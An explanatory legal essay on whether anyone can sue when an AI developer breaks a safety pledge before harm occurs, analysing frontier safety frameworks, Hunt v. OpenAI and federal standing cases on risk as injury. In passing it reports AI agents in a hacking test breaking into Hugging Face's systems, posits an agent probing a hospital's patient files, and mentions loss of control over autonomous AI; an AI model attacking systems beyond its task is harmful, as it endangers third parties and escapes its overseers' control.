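# Standing, injury and remedies when an AI safety pledge is broken before any harm

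## What a broken safety pledge is, and why it may injure nobody yet

A safety pledge is a developer's public promise to take or refrain from specific actions to prevent serious harm from its AI models. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have made many such promises since 2023. They have promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards to those that have them, and withhold any model they cannot make safe. Most of these promises appear in a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

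A company can break an AI safety pledge without hurting anyone. Similarly, an airline that skips a promised engine inspection breaks its promise that day, but the plane will most likely land safely. Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened or is about to, so they may refuse to hear a case from someone who learns that a developer skipped a promised test. Whether a public promise legally binds the company is a separate dispute in contract and consumer law, but even if it does, the difficulty about injury remains.

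### What developers have promised

The widest set of pledges dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and assess its models before deploying them. The companies can change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", as long as they explain the changes publicly, according to the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

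Some pledges are promises of resources. The Seoul signatories promised "sufficient resources" for carrying out their other commitments, but no outsider could check what was sufficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more definite. It promises that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, the company will "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers. OpenAI pledged a specific amount, 20 percent of its computing power, for safety research. When a company breaks a promise like this, its researchers go without equipment or colleagues and any safety benefits their work would have produced are lost, but it is hard to identify anyone outside the company who has lost something.

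Other pledges concern what a company does before a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A skipped test is probably the easiest breach to prove, because one need only show that no test came before the release.

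Companies have also promised to stop. At Seoul they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. OpenAI's own version applies at a higher threshold, "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" then until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve company frameworks and for halting development in eight.

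OpenAI had to apply its halt promise in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical threshold for its coming model Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Smaller-scale training then continued under tighter controls, while the largest run waited until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this sequence, confirms the Critical rating, and judges OpenAI's safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a *Safety overview* (2026).

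Whether OpenAI did "halt further development" is debatable, because it stopped some work, continued other work, and decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Someone who thought the smaller runs should also have stopped would first have to show that "halt" covered them. The wording may also change. Between the first announcement and the release, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

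Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that dropped the promise. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments". A company that openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it has a decent argument that it broke nothing, so a plaintiff has to establish which version was in force on the day of the alleged breach.

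Loose drafting also makes it difficult to tell afterwards whether companies kept their commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Most companies had hedged decisions as large as pausing development with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

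### The questions a court asks

When someone sues over a broken safety promise, a judge asks four separate questions: whether the company owed a legal duty and to whom, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach has injured this plaintiff or is about to, and whether the court could order anything that would help. A company that broke a clear duty may still win because the wrong person sued.

Standing is the right of a particular plaintiff to have a court decide a particular claim. In US federal courts the requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which confines those courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, explains it as a stake in the dispute large enough to make the case a real contest between opponents. The leading decision is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), in which an environmental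 group challenged a regulation under the federal endangered species law. The Supreme Court set out three elements there:

- Injury in fact is a real and personal harm that the plaintiff has already suffered or that is imminent.
- Causation means that the harm is "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct, in the phrase that FindLaw's *Article III Standing Requirements* quotes.
- Redressability means that the order the plaintiff wants would probably cure or reduce the injury.

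The wildlife group lost. Some of its members hoped to see endangered animals abroad again one day, but they had no definite travel plans, and the Court did not treat a possible loss on some future trip as imminent. State courts set their own rules on standing, some of which are less strict.

A plaintiff suing over a skipped AI test would have trouble with all three elements of standing. The injury has not happened and may never happen. If it does, it will probably result from the independent choices of a terrorist or a hacker, which makes it harder to trace to the company. And an order against one developer would leave its rivals' models on the market. Anthropic justified its 2026 change of policy partly on the ground that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and a defendant could use the same reasoning to argue that stopping one model would not make the plaintiff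 noticeably safer.

Plaintiffs who establish standing can ask for remedies such as damages or an injunction. Damages are money paid to make good a loss, so there must be a loss to measure. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, which makes it the natural request when a danger has not yet caused harm. A preliminary injunction lasts until trial, and a temporary restraining order lasts only until the court can hold a hearing.

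A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a law, whether or not anyone was harmed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Civil penalties also depend on a legislature having passed a suitable law and, usually, on an official who wants to enforce it.

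### Who might sue

The candidates differ a good deal in what they could say they had lost:

- A customer could claim to have paid for a tested product and received an untested one.
- A bystander, who may never have used the model, could claim a higher chance of injury or death.
- A nonprofit could point to staff time and money that it diverted to countering the danger, or to injuries among its members.
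- An investor could claim to have overpaid for shares because the company misdescribed its precautions.
- A state could claim a threat to the health and economy of its residents.
- A regulator does not need a loss of its own, because its right to sue comes from the statute that it enforces.

Only the bystander and the state are complaining about the danger itself. The customer and the investor have lost money, and the nonprofit's loss is mostly financial too. A court can recognise those losses without deciding whether the model was ever dangerous.

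### One breach from start to finish

A hypothetical developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to build safeguards before releasing any model that gives a novice real help.

In January, with a rival about to launch, managers cancel the test. The company has not technically broken its promise yet, since it could still run the test before release. A court order would do the most good and burden the company least at this point, because it would require the company only to run the test and wait a few weeks before deciding whether to release. But hardly anyone outside the company knows about the cancellation, and nobody can show a loss.

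The breach is complete when the company releases the model in February. Customers who pay $20 a month for a product advertised as tested now have a small, well-defined claim, worth perhaps a dollar or two a month to each of them, or nothing to those who never heard of the pledge. A bystander's chance of dying in an attack may also have risen, but the best evidence of how much would be the result of the test the company skipped.

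As months pass without incident, the bystander's case, if anything, gets weaker, because the company's lawyers can more easily call the danger speculative. Suppose a journalist uncovers the cancelled test in July. If the share price then drops, investors have a loss they can state in dollars. A nonprofit that spends $200,000 on its own tests of the model can document the expense, though the company will reply that the group chose to spend the money. Officials may now open an investigation if a statute covers the conduct.

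A broken pledge may never lead to physical harm. The model may have been harmless, or it may have been dangerous but nobody with bad intentions thought to use it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is true, and the company may never find out. Customers and investors still have their financial claims, but nobody has a physical injury to bring to court.

In the other, a small group uses the model to produce a pathogen and thousands of people die. Survivors and bereaved families have injuries that no judge would doubt, but they still have to prove that the attackers relied on this model, that the promised test would have revealed the ability, and that the company would then have held the model back. An injunction might protect other people from another attack, but it comes too late for these plaintiffs, who can only ask for money.

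### Why money afterwards falls short

Ordinary accident law can work despite a delay between careless conduct and injury. A driver may speed for years without paying anybody, and when he hits someone, his insurer compensates the victim. The prospect of paying is also supposed to make him careful. Compensation and deterrence both depend on the defendant being able to cover the loss.

The pledges concern much larger losses. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the hypothetical disaster cost $300 billion and the company could raise $50 billion by selling everything it owns, the victims would recover about 17 cents on the dollar. A richer company could pay more, but much of a technology company's value lies in its share price, which would probably collapse in the same week.

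The shortfall also affects the decision in January. Suppose cancelling the test raises the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand. The expected harm is 0.001 × $300 billion, or $300 million, but the company's expected bill is only 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million, because it cannot pay out more than it has. If launching early earns the company an extra $100 million, cancelling the test leaves it $50 million better off in expectation and society as a whole, including the company, $200 million worse off. Economists call a defendant who cannot pay in full for the harm it causes "judgment-proof", and the threat of damages deters such a defendant too little even if every victim sues and wins.

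In the worst cases, suing after the harm may be of little use. OpenAI estimates that spreading the ability to create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths. Relatives can usually sue on behalf of the dead, but an outbreak on that scale would kill whole families, leaving no one to sue for them, and the company might not survive either. Stelling and colleagues also list loss of control over autonomous AI systems among the harms that could be irreversible or global, and a bad enough case might leave no working court to sue in. The pledges single out these same harms. OpenAI, for example, tracks a category of danger most closely only if, among other criteria, the severe harm would be felt at once or could not feasibly be remedied.

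## Hunt v. OpenAI: a federal court finds no standing

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court on 6 May 2025, before any disaster had occurred. Representing himself, he asked for an order keeping ChatGPT and the company's other products out of the state until OpenAI showed it had "comprehensive safety measures" in place, including some it had already promised. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), on 17 September because Hunt had no standing. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI's products were dangerous or whether the company had to keep its promises.

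### What Hunt wanted

Hunt had spent two years working with state legislators on proposals to create an Office of AI Safety and to make Hawaii act on AI risks before any harm appeared. The proposals failed early. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban. OpenAI could end the pause by giving safety research the 20 percent of its computing power it had once pledged, following the plans in its "Planning for AGI and Beyond", and restoring the oversight that its board had removed. He also wanted safeguards against election manipulation and protocols to protect Hawaii's culture and natural resources. Hunt described all this as holding the company to standards it had publicly endorsed. That description fits the research pledge but probably not the Hawaiian protocols.

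None of his claims was for breaking a promise. He brought five under state law:

- Public nuisance: OpenAI was unreasonably interfering with rights that everyone in Hawaii shares.
- Public trust: the state constitution requires Hawaii to protect its natural resources, and Hunt wanted to hold OpenAI to that duty.
- Design defect: OpenAI's systems were less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, particularly since the company had removed safeguards it once considered essential.
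- Failure to warn: OpenAI had not told people enough about known risks, such as misinformation and deceptive behaviour by its models.
- Negligent design: OpenAI had put commercial interests ahead of reasonable care.

Hunt used the broken promises as evidence, alleging, for example, that OpenAI had dropped significant guardrails against misinformation in April 2025, in "a dramatic departure" from its earlier commitments.

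The public trust claim was the weakest, and the judge permanently rejected it. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) reports that Hunt relied on a 2024 settlement, but that settlement came from a climate case against Hawaii's transport department. The constitutional duty belongs to the state and its agencies, so a private company cannot break it. Hunt replied that government bodies in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them.

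OpenAI moved to dismiss the whole case on 17 June. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), it argued that Hunt had no sufficient injury, that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that his complaints were really about policy. The judge ruled on standing without a hearing and did not decide the policy argument.

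### Harms that "could" happen

A plaintiff who wants an injunction has to show a future injury. The judge took the test from *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which the Supreme Court required the threatened injury to be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs there were lawyers, human rights organisations and others who challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Their work involved talking to such people, and they feared that the government would listen in.

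The Court said five things would all have to happen before the law harmed the plaintiffs. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law instead of another power, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting communications, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations among them. The Court called this a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities" and found no standing.

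If each of the five steps in this chain has a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Many of the disasters that safety pledges address require a similar chain, in which someone must want to cause mass harm, choose this company's model, get past its safeguards, carry out the attack, and injure the plaintiff.

The judge quoted eight of Hunt's allegations and emphasised the hedging word in each. Hunt alleged, for example, that professional services jobs "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that security problems "might" affect defence infrastructure. The judge found all eight harms too speculative to be certainly impending, and the economic and social ones too vague to be concrete.

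Hunt could not have fixed this by changing "could" to "will". At this stage a judge accepts a plaintiff's factual allegations but not bare conclusions, so a prediction that AI will wreck tourism needs supporting facts. It seems more important that none of the eight passages was about mass death, the harm that the strictest pledges are meant to prevent. Hunt did recount warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders, but the judge analyzed the claims about jobs, tourism, language and misinformation, and did not address how likely a catastrophe would have to be before someone at risk from it could sue.

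The choice of test is also open to criticism. The judge also quoted *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), which requires a "sufficient likelihood" of future injury, and that sounds much lower than certainty. In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. Hunt would probably have lost under any of these tests. But someone with good evidence of a 10 percent risk would lose if a judge took "certainly impending" literally, and might win under "substantial risk".

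In *Thele v. Google*, decided on 7 July 2026, a federal court in California also rejected a claim based on what "could" have happened, although the data collection at issue may already have taken place. Two users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini AI features by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where people previously had to opt in. They said Gemini "could have" picked up financial, medical or employment details from their messages. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case, mainly because they had not alleged that anything happened to their own data, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Wen (2026), a litigator at a firm that defends companies in such cases, reads the decision broadly to mean that a plaintiff has to allege what an AI tool actually did, because what it could do is not an injury.

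That principle is broader than the case required. The users lacked a fact about the past that they might be able to supply, and MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) notes that the judge let them amend their complaint. The judge also denied them standing to seek an injunction, partly because they could avoid any future harm by turning Gemini off. A bystander cannot turn off a stranger's access to a model that helps make pathogens, so if anything, this part of *Thele* gives the bystander a way to distinguish the case.

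### Harms that everyone shares

Even an imminent injury has to be the plaintiff's own. The judge found that Hunt had described broad risks to Hawaii's economy and culture without showing how they would affect him differently from other residents.

Whether a catastrophe would affect the plaintiff "differently" from other people is arguably the wrong test. When a ferry sinks, every passenger suffers a personal injury, even if they all suffer the same one. The Supreme Court made this point about mass accidents in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), which the judge cited for other purposes. So a claim about a pandemic does not fail merely because the pandemic would harm everyone, since each person it would kill has a very personal stake.

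Hunt's simpler problem was that he sued over harm to the state's economy and culture and said too little about harm to himself. He is a lawyer, and law is one of the professional services he expected AI to disrupt. If he had lost clients to ChatGPT, he could have said so and put a figure on the loss. But that loss would have come from cheap competition, and OpenAI never pledged to protect lawyers from that.

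He argued instead that his expertise in AI risk and his years of advocacy gave him a stake, and he cited decisions of the Hawaii Supreme Court. The judge replied that a plaintiff in federal court must pass the stricter federal test, and found plenty of authority that expertise is not enough to pass it. In *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), for instance, a federal appeals court told a man with "computer expertise" that his professional insight was irrelevant.

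This part of the ruling looks sound. If knowing about a danger were enough for standing, any AI researcher could sue over any model. But the defect can be easy to fix. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), which the judge also cited, the Supreme Court held that the Sierra Club's long interest in conservation did not entitle it to challenge a planned ski resort. The club then amended its complaint to say that its members used the valley where the resort was planned, and the case went ahead.

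Hunt could also have sued in a Hawaii state court, where he thought his expertise would count. OpenAI could probably have moved the case to federal court, because the parties were from different states. But if the federal judge then found no standing, the judge would normally have had to send the case back to state court, and Hunt could still have argued it there.

The judge ended this part of the ruling with *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a California consumer class action against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Mealey's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024), the plaintiffs filed a lengthy complaint about AI training under the state's Unfair Competition Law and other laws. In that case, Judge Chhabria objected to "rhetoric and policy grievances" and to more than three pages on copyright, though the plaintiffs had made no copyright claim. He told them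 that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" (quoted in ciplawyer.cn, 2024).

*Cousart* is rather weak support for a ruling on standing, because Chhabria's reported criticisms are about what the plaintiffs put in their complaint, and the next plaintiff can leave the rhetoric out. The case is still a useful warning against opening a complaint with many pages on the future of humanity.

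### Stopping one company but not its rivals

OpenAI also argued that an order against it would not help Hunt, even if he had shown an imminent injury of his own. Other companies offered AI systems in Hawaii, and Hunt had not alleged that theirs had adequate safeguards. Hunt answered that OpenAI dominated the market and that stopping a major contributor to a problem is enough, even if others continue.

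He relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) for this. Massachusetts, which was losing coastal land to rising seas, had challenged the federal Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court found standing even though American cars were one of many sources of warming worldwide and it was unclear how much new rules would help.

The Hawaii judge distinguished the case because Congress had authorised this type of challenge to the agency's decisions, and the Supreme Court had held that someone with such a procedural right need not meet "all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy". Hunt had no such right and was suing a private company under general state law.

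That is correct but incomplete. The Supreme Court also reasoned that a remedy can be worth having even if it only slows or reduces a harm, and this reasoning does not obviously depend on a statute. Hunt could have argued this more forcefully, though OpenAI would have replied that Massachusetts got special treatment because it was a state.

Whether a partial remedy helps depends on how the danger arises. Greenhouse gases add up, so each ton a car does not emit means one ton less in the atmosphere. Some AI risks add up too. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a model and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. Stopping one developer lowers it to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent. A single order would thus reduce the plaintiff's risk by about a fifth, which seems like a decent improvement.

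Deliberate misuse is different because an attacker who cannot get help making a pathogen from one company's model can try the other four. If those are equally capable and equally badly guarded, the order barely reduces the risk. It would reduce the risk a great deal if only the defendant's model could really help, or if the other companies had much better safeguards. The plaintiff therefore needs evidence comparing the models, which is hard to get if the defendant skipped its test.

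Hunt made this harder by asking only that OpenAI's products be removed from Hawaii. That might have protected a paralegal's job in Honolulu, at least until her employer bought a rival product. But someone in Ohio could still use the same model to make a pathogen, and the disease would reach Hawaii by plane. To reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, an order would have to change what OpenAI did everywhere.

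Many of the harms Hunt described also had little to do with the promises he wanted restored. More computing power for safety research would not protect jobs, and a safer model might replace more workers, because more businesses would trust it. A plaintiff who relies on a pledge has to allege the kind of injury it was supposed to prevent. If the pledge was to test models for hacking ability, for example, the plaintiff would need to point to a computer system that someone may hack.

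Suing all the rivals together would only partly answer the argument about them. Four nonprofits tried this in a California state court in November 2026, when Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. A plaintiff needs a case against each defendant, so if only one company skipped its promised test, the plaintiff can sue only that company for it, and the rest can go on selling their models. No American court can control every developer abroad or recall model files that people have already downloaded.

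### What a better complaint could fix

The judge thought Hunt could "conceivably" improve his four remaining claims and gave him until 8 October 2025 to amend them. Hunt needed the court's permission to add new parties, such as OpenAI's rivals.

On 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond to Hunt's amended complaint and his request to stop the use of AI in Hawaii, as Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports. OpenAI replied that the harms were still only potential and that keeping it out of Hawaii would not cure them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). The readily available reports end there, and it is unclear whether or how the judge ruled on the amended complaint or the restraining order.

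Representing himself probably contributed to Hunt's defeat. When he replaced his first complaint in May 2025, his original requests for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction lapsed, and he did not file new ones. An experienced litigator would probably have refiled them and would probably not have brought a public trust claim against a private company. Judges usually read complaints generously when people represent themselves, but the judge did not do this for Hunt because Hunt was a lawyer.

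Better lawyers might not have saved Hunt's case, though, since the Justice Department's lawyers also lost a case that relied on predicted injury. The federal government sued Hawaii in 2025 to stop the state from suing fossil fuel companies in state court. It lost in April 2026 before another judge of the same court, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Defendants’ Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). The government was predicting how a lawsuit that Hawaii had not yet filed might turn out and injure it, and the judge did not consider this a concrete injury, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026).

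Neither ruling binds other judges, even in Hawaii. A different trial judge could read *Clapper* less strictly or give more weight to a partial remedy. So a future plaintiff has some reason to try, and the best case to start with would have a named victim. In April 2026 a woman who said that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her persuaded a San Francisco judge to make OpenAI keep his account locked (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Although that was a state court, a federal judge would probably have accepted her standing too, because she could identify the person threatening her, the account he used and what she was afraid of.

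A threat to a specific computer system would help in much the same way. A hospital in Honolulu, for example, might have records showing that an OpenAI agent has been trying to break into its patient files. The hospital could show a threat to its own property and trace it to one company, and an order making OpenAI control its agents would stop these break-in attempts whatever Google or Anthropic did. This example is less far-fetched than it was when Hunt sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026.

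Something has already begun to happen to both the woman and the hospital, which gives them an advantage that good drafting can't supply. Some AI disasters might also be preceded by failed attacks or small accidents that give somebody an early injury to sue over, but others might not. A group using a model to make a pathogen would try hard to leave no sign before releasing it, and until then nobody could say who would get sick. A lawyer can gather expert evidence that the risk is 1 percent a year and describe exactly how the plaintiff would die, but cannot honestly plead that the death is certainly impending.

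A court that will hear a case only once the harm is nearly certain also has to act quickly, but ordinary civil cases move slowly. OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss Hunt's case on 17 June 2025, and the judge granted it exactly three months later, before either side had produced any evidence. A judge can rule on a request for a restraining order within days, but the plaintiff first has to know that the harm is coming.

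## How much added risk counts as an injury: the ozone, tire and credit-report cases

A plaintiff who can't show that a disaster is nearly certain might argue instead that the broken pledge has already injured her by making her slightly more likely to die. On this view, the added risk is itself the injury, and it exists from the day of the breach even if nothing ever goes wrong. Federal judges have considered this argument many times in environmental and consumer cases. They have counted some surprisingly small risks as injuries and rejected some larger ones.

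### A 1 in 200,000 risk of skin cancer

The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. One of the smallest risks it has accepted as an injury was in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a soil pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty, required developed countries to stop producing it by 2005, except for critical uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed 7,659 metric tons of new supply under that exception. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the country should first use up its existing stocks.

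A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation. The group's expert estimated that the new supply would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts, but nobody could say who would be affected. In March 2006 the court dismissed the case because it had calculated each member's annual risk and considered it trivial. The group asked for a rehearing. The EPA's expert, who had built the model that both sides used, then told the judges that a lifetime figure was more appropriate than an annual one. In August the same three judges withdrew their ruling and found that the group had standing.

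The EPA estimated each person's added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at about 1 in 129,000, and the pesticide industry estimated it at 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so the expected number of cancers among them was about 3.9 using the EPA's figure and 2.5 using the industry's. The court inferred that two to four members would get cancer because of the rule.

The unit used to express the risk changed between March and August, but the danger was the same. Spread evenly over 80 years, a risk of 1 in 200,000 is 1 in 16 million a year. A lifetime figure probably suits ozone damage, which builds up slowly and lasts, but it is a little worrying that the result could depend on the choice of unit.

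The judges did not decide what risk would be too small, or whether courts should use numbers to judge this at all. They noted that appeals courts disagreed about whether any scientifically demonstrable increase in the threat of death or serious illness is enough. One of the more generous decisions they cited was *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), in which the federal appeals court for New York let a man who ate beef challenge the government's rules on sick cattle, although nobody had yet found mad cow disease in the American herd. That court reasoned that a plaintiff needs to show less probability when the harm would be more severe, a principle that would especially help a plaintiff worried about an AI catastrophe.

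The environmental group lost anyway. In the same opinion, the court held that the treaty members' later decisions, which the group relied on, were not law that American courts could enforce.

### A larger risk of death that failed

Less than a year later, the D.C. Circuit was much more sceptical in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). After a series of fatal tire blowouts, Congress had ordered the government to require new cars to have a warning system for significantly under-inflated tires. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the resulting standard was too weak. The warning light could take 20 minutes to come on, did not have to work with replacement tires, and in most cases came on only when the pressure was 25 percent below the recommended level. The group said several hundred Americans a year would be injured in crashes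 that a better standard would prevent.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, accepted that a car crash is a concrete and personal injury even if many people have one. But he questioned whether the injury was imminent, because a crash was a remote possibility for any particular member. He also refused to let the group add its members' risks together, reasoning that 130,000 remote claims are all still remote. This is hard to reconcile with the ozone ruling, which used the size of the membership to predict that somebody would fall ill, even though each member's risk was tiny. Judge Raymond Randolph, who had written the ozone opinion, nevertheless joined Kavanaugh's.

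Kavanaugh also gave three reasons for not treating the added risk itself as the injury. He argued that a risk is abstract until something happens, and that it isn't personal because it falls on everyone in the same way. His third reason was that the Supreme Court distinguishes imminent injuries from merely possible ones, a distinction that would disappear if plaintiffs could redescribe every possible injury as a present risk. The third reason seems the strongest. The second is often false, since someone who drives 30,000 miles a year faces more risk from a bad tire than someone who drives 3,000.

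The judge said he would have rejected the group's claim at once if he had only the Supreme Court's decisions to follow. But his own court's earlier rulings bound him, and he drew a two-part test from them. A plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. For example, raising a person's chance of dying from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million is a tenfold increase, but the resulting probability is still tiny. If a 30 percent chance of heart disease rises to 30.001 percent, the probability is high but has hardly changed. The court set no numerical thresholds but said it would apply both parts very strictly.

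It let Public Citizen file more evidence, and the group's statistician produced some impressive figures. He estimated that the 25 percent trigger alone raised each member's lifetime risk of dying by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000, which is between about 1 in 83,000 and 1 in 12,000. Even the low estimate was higher than both figures in the ozone case, and it was a risk of death. But in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the judges found the group's evidence inadequate and dismissed the case:

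- The statistician had included recalled tires, which usually fail because of defects and not because of low pressure.
- He had counted the 58 percent of cars in which a different trigger would turn the light on sooner, and ignored the 39 percent in which it would turn on later.
- To measure the effect of the 20-minute delay, he had used the share of commutes shorter than that, although people with short commutes also take longer trips.
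- On replacement tires, the group had said it would accept a list of compatible tires in the owner's manual, but it never estimated how much safer such a list would make anyone.

A plaintiff suing over a safety pledge could easily repeat the mistake about the list. She has to compare what the company did with the least it could have done to keep its promise. Under the Seoul commitments, a company could keep its word just by publicly explaining a change of approach. She would then need to show that the explanation would have made her safer, which seems very difficult.

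Judge David Sentelle agreed that the case had to be dismissed but disliked weighing probabilistic harm. He thought that judges who kept doing it would end up "looking more and more like legislatures rather than courts". He had a point, because the court had spent pages on commuting times and recalled tires without reaching the question of whether the agency had broken the law. But the stricter test in *Clapper*, that an injury be "certainly impending", also requires judges to assess probability, and they do so without explaining how they estimated it.

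A plaintiff who sues an AI developer for breaking its pledge would have one less thing to prove than Public Citizen did, though she would usually still have to predict what an attacker will do with the model. Public Citizen sued the government for regulating carmakers too lightly, and the Supreme Court makes standing harder to establish when a plaintiff challenges the government's regulation of someone else, so the group had to show that carmakers would do no more than the standard required.

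### Risk can support an injunction but not damages

TransUnion, an American credit-reporting company, sold reports with an alert for any consumer whose name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. Sergio Ramirez found out when a salesman refused to sell him a car because he was on "a terrorist list". He sued on behalf of 8,185 people. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors and kept the alerts on the other 6,332 in its own files. A jury awarded more than $60 million, or about $7,300 each, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

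In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the 6,332 had no standing to claim damages. Kavanaugh, again writing for the majority, compared an unsent alert to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The 6,332 had argued that they faced a real risk because TransUnion might have sent the alerts at any time.

Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If he crashes into her, she can sue over the crash, but she has no claim if she gets home safely. By the time a court awards damages, it can usually tell which happened, so it doesn't need to compensate her for the risk.

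The Court said that a person may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", and that plaintiffs must show standing separately for each remedy they want. If a developer releases a model without its promised test, a bystander might be able to get an order that the company run the test, provided the risk meets that standard. But she couldn't collect money for the months she had already been exposed to the risk.

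The majority left room for an exception where exposure to a risk causes a separate harm, such as an emotional injury. Most of the 6,332 couldn't rely on this because there was no evidence that they knew about the alerts. Someone who loses sleep after reading about a cancelled test is in a better position, although the Court did not decide whether such distress is enough. It would be odd if it were, because she could sue while a neighbour who faced the same risk but didn't follow the news could not.

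The class relied on *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), in which a man sued a people-search website for allegedly publishing a false profile of him. The Court said there that a "risk of real harm" can sometimes make an injury concrete enough. The *TransUnion* majority confined this remark to injunctions, because the Court had supported it by citing *Clapper*, whose plaintiffs wanted an injunction. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Robins had sued for money, and that the Court had sent his case back for a lower court to consider whether the degree of risk was sufficient. Thomas seems to be right about *Spokeo*, but lower courts have to follow the *TransUnion* majority.

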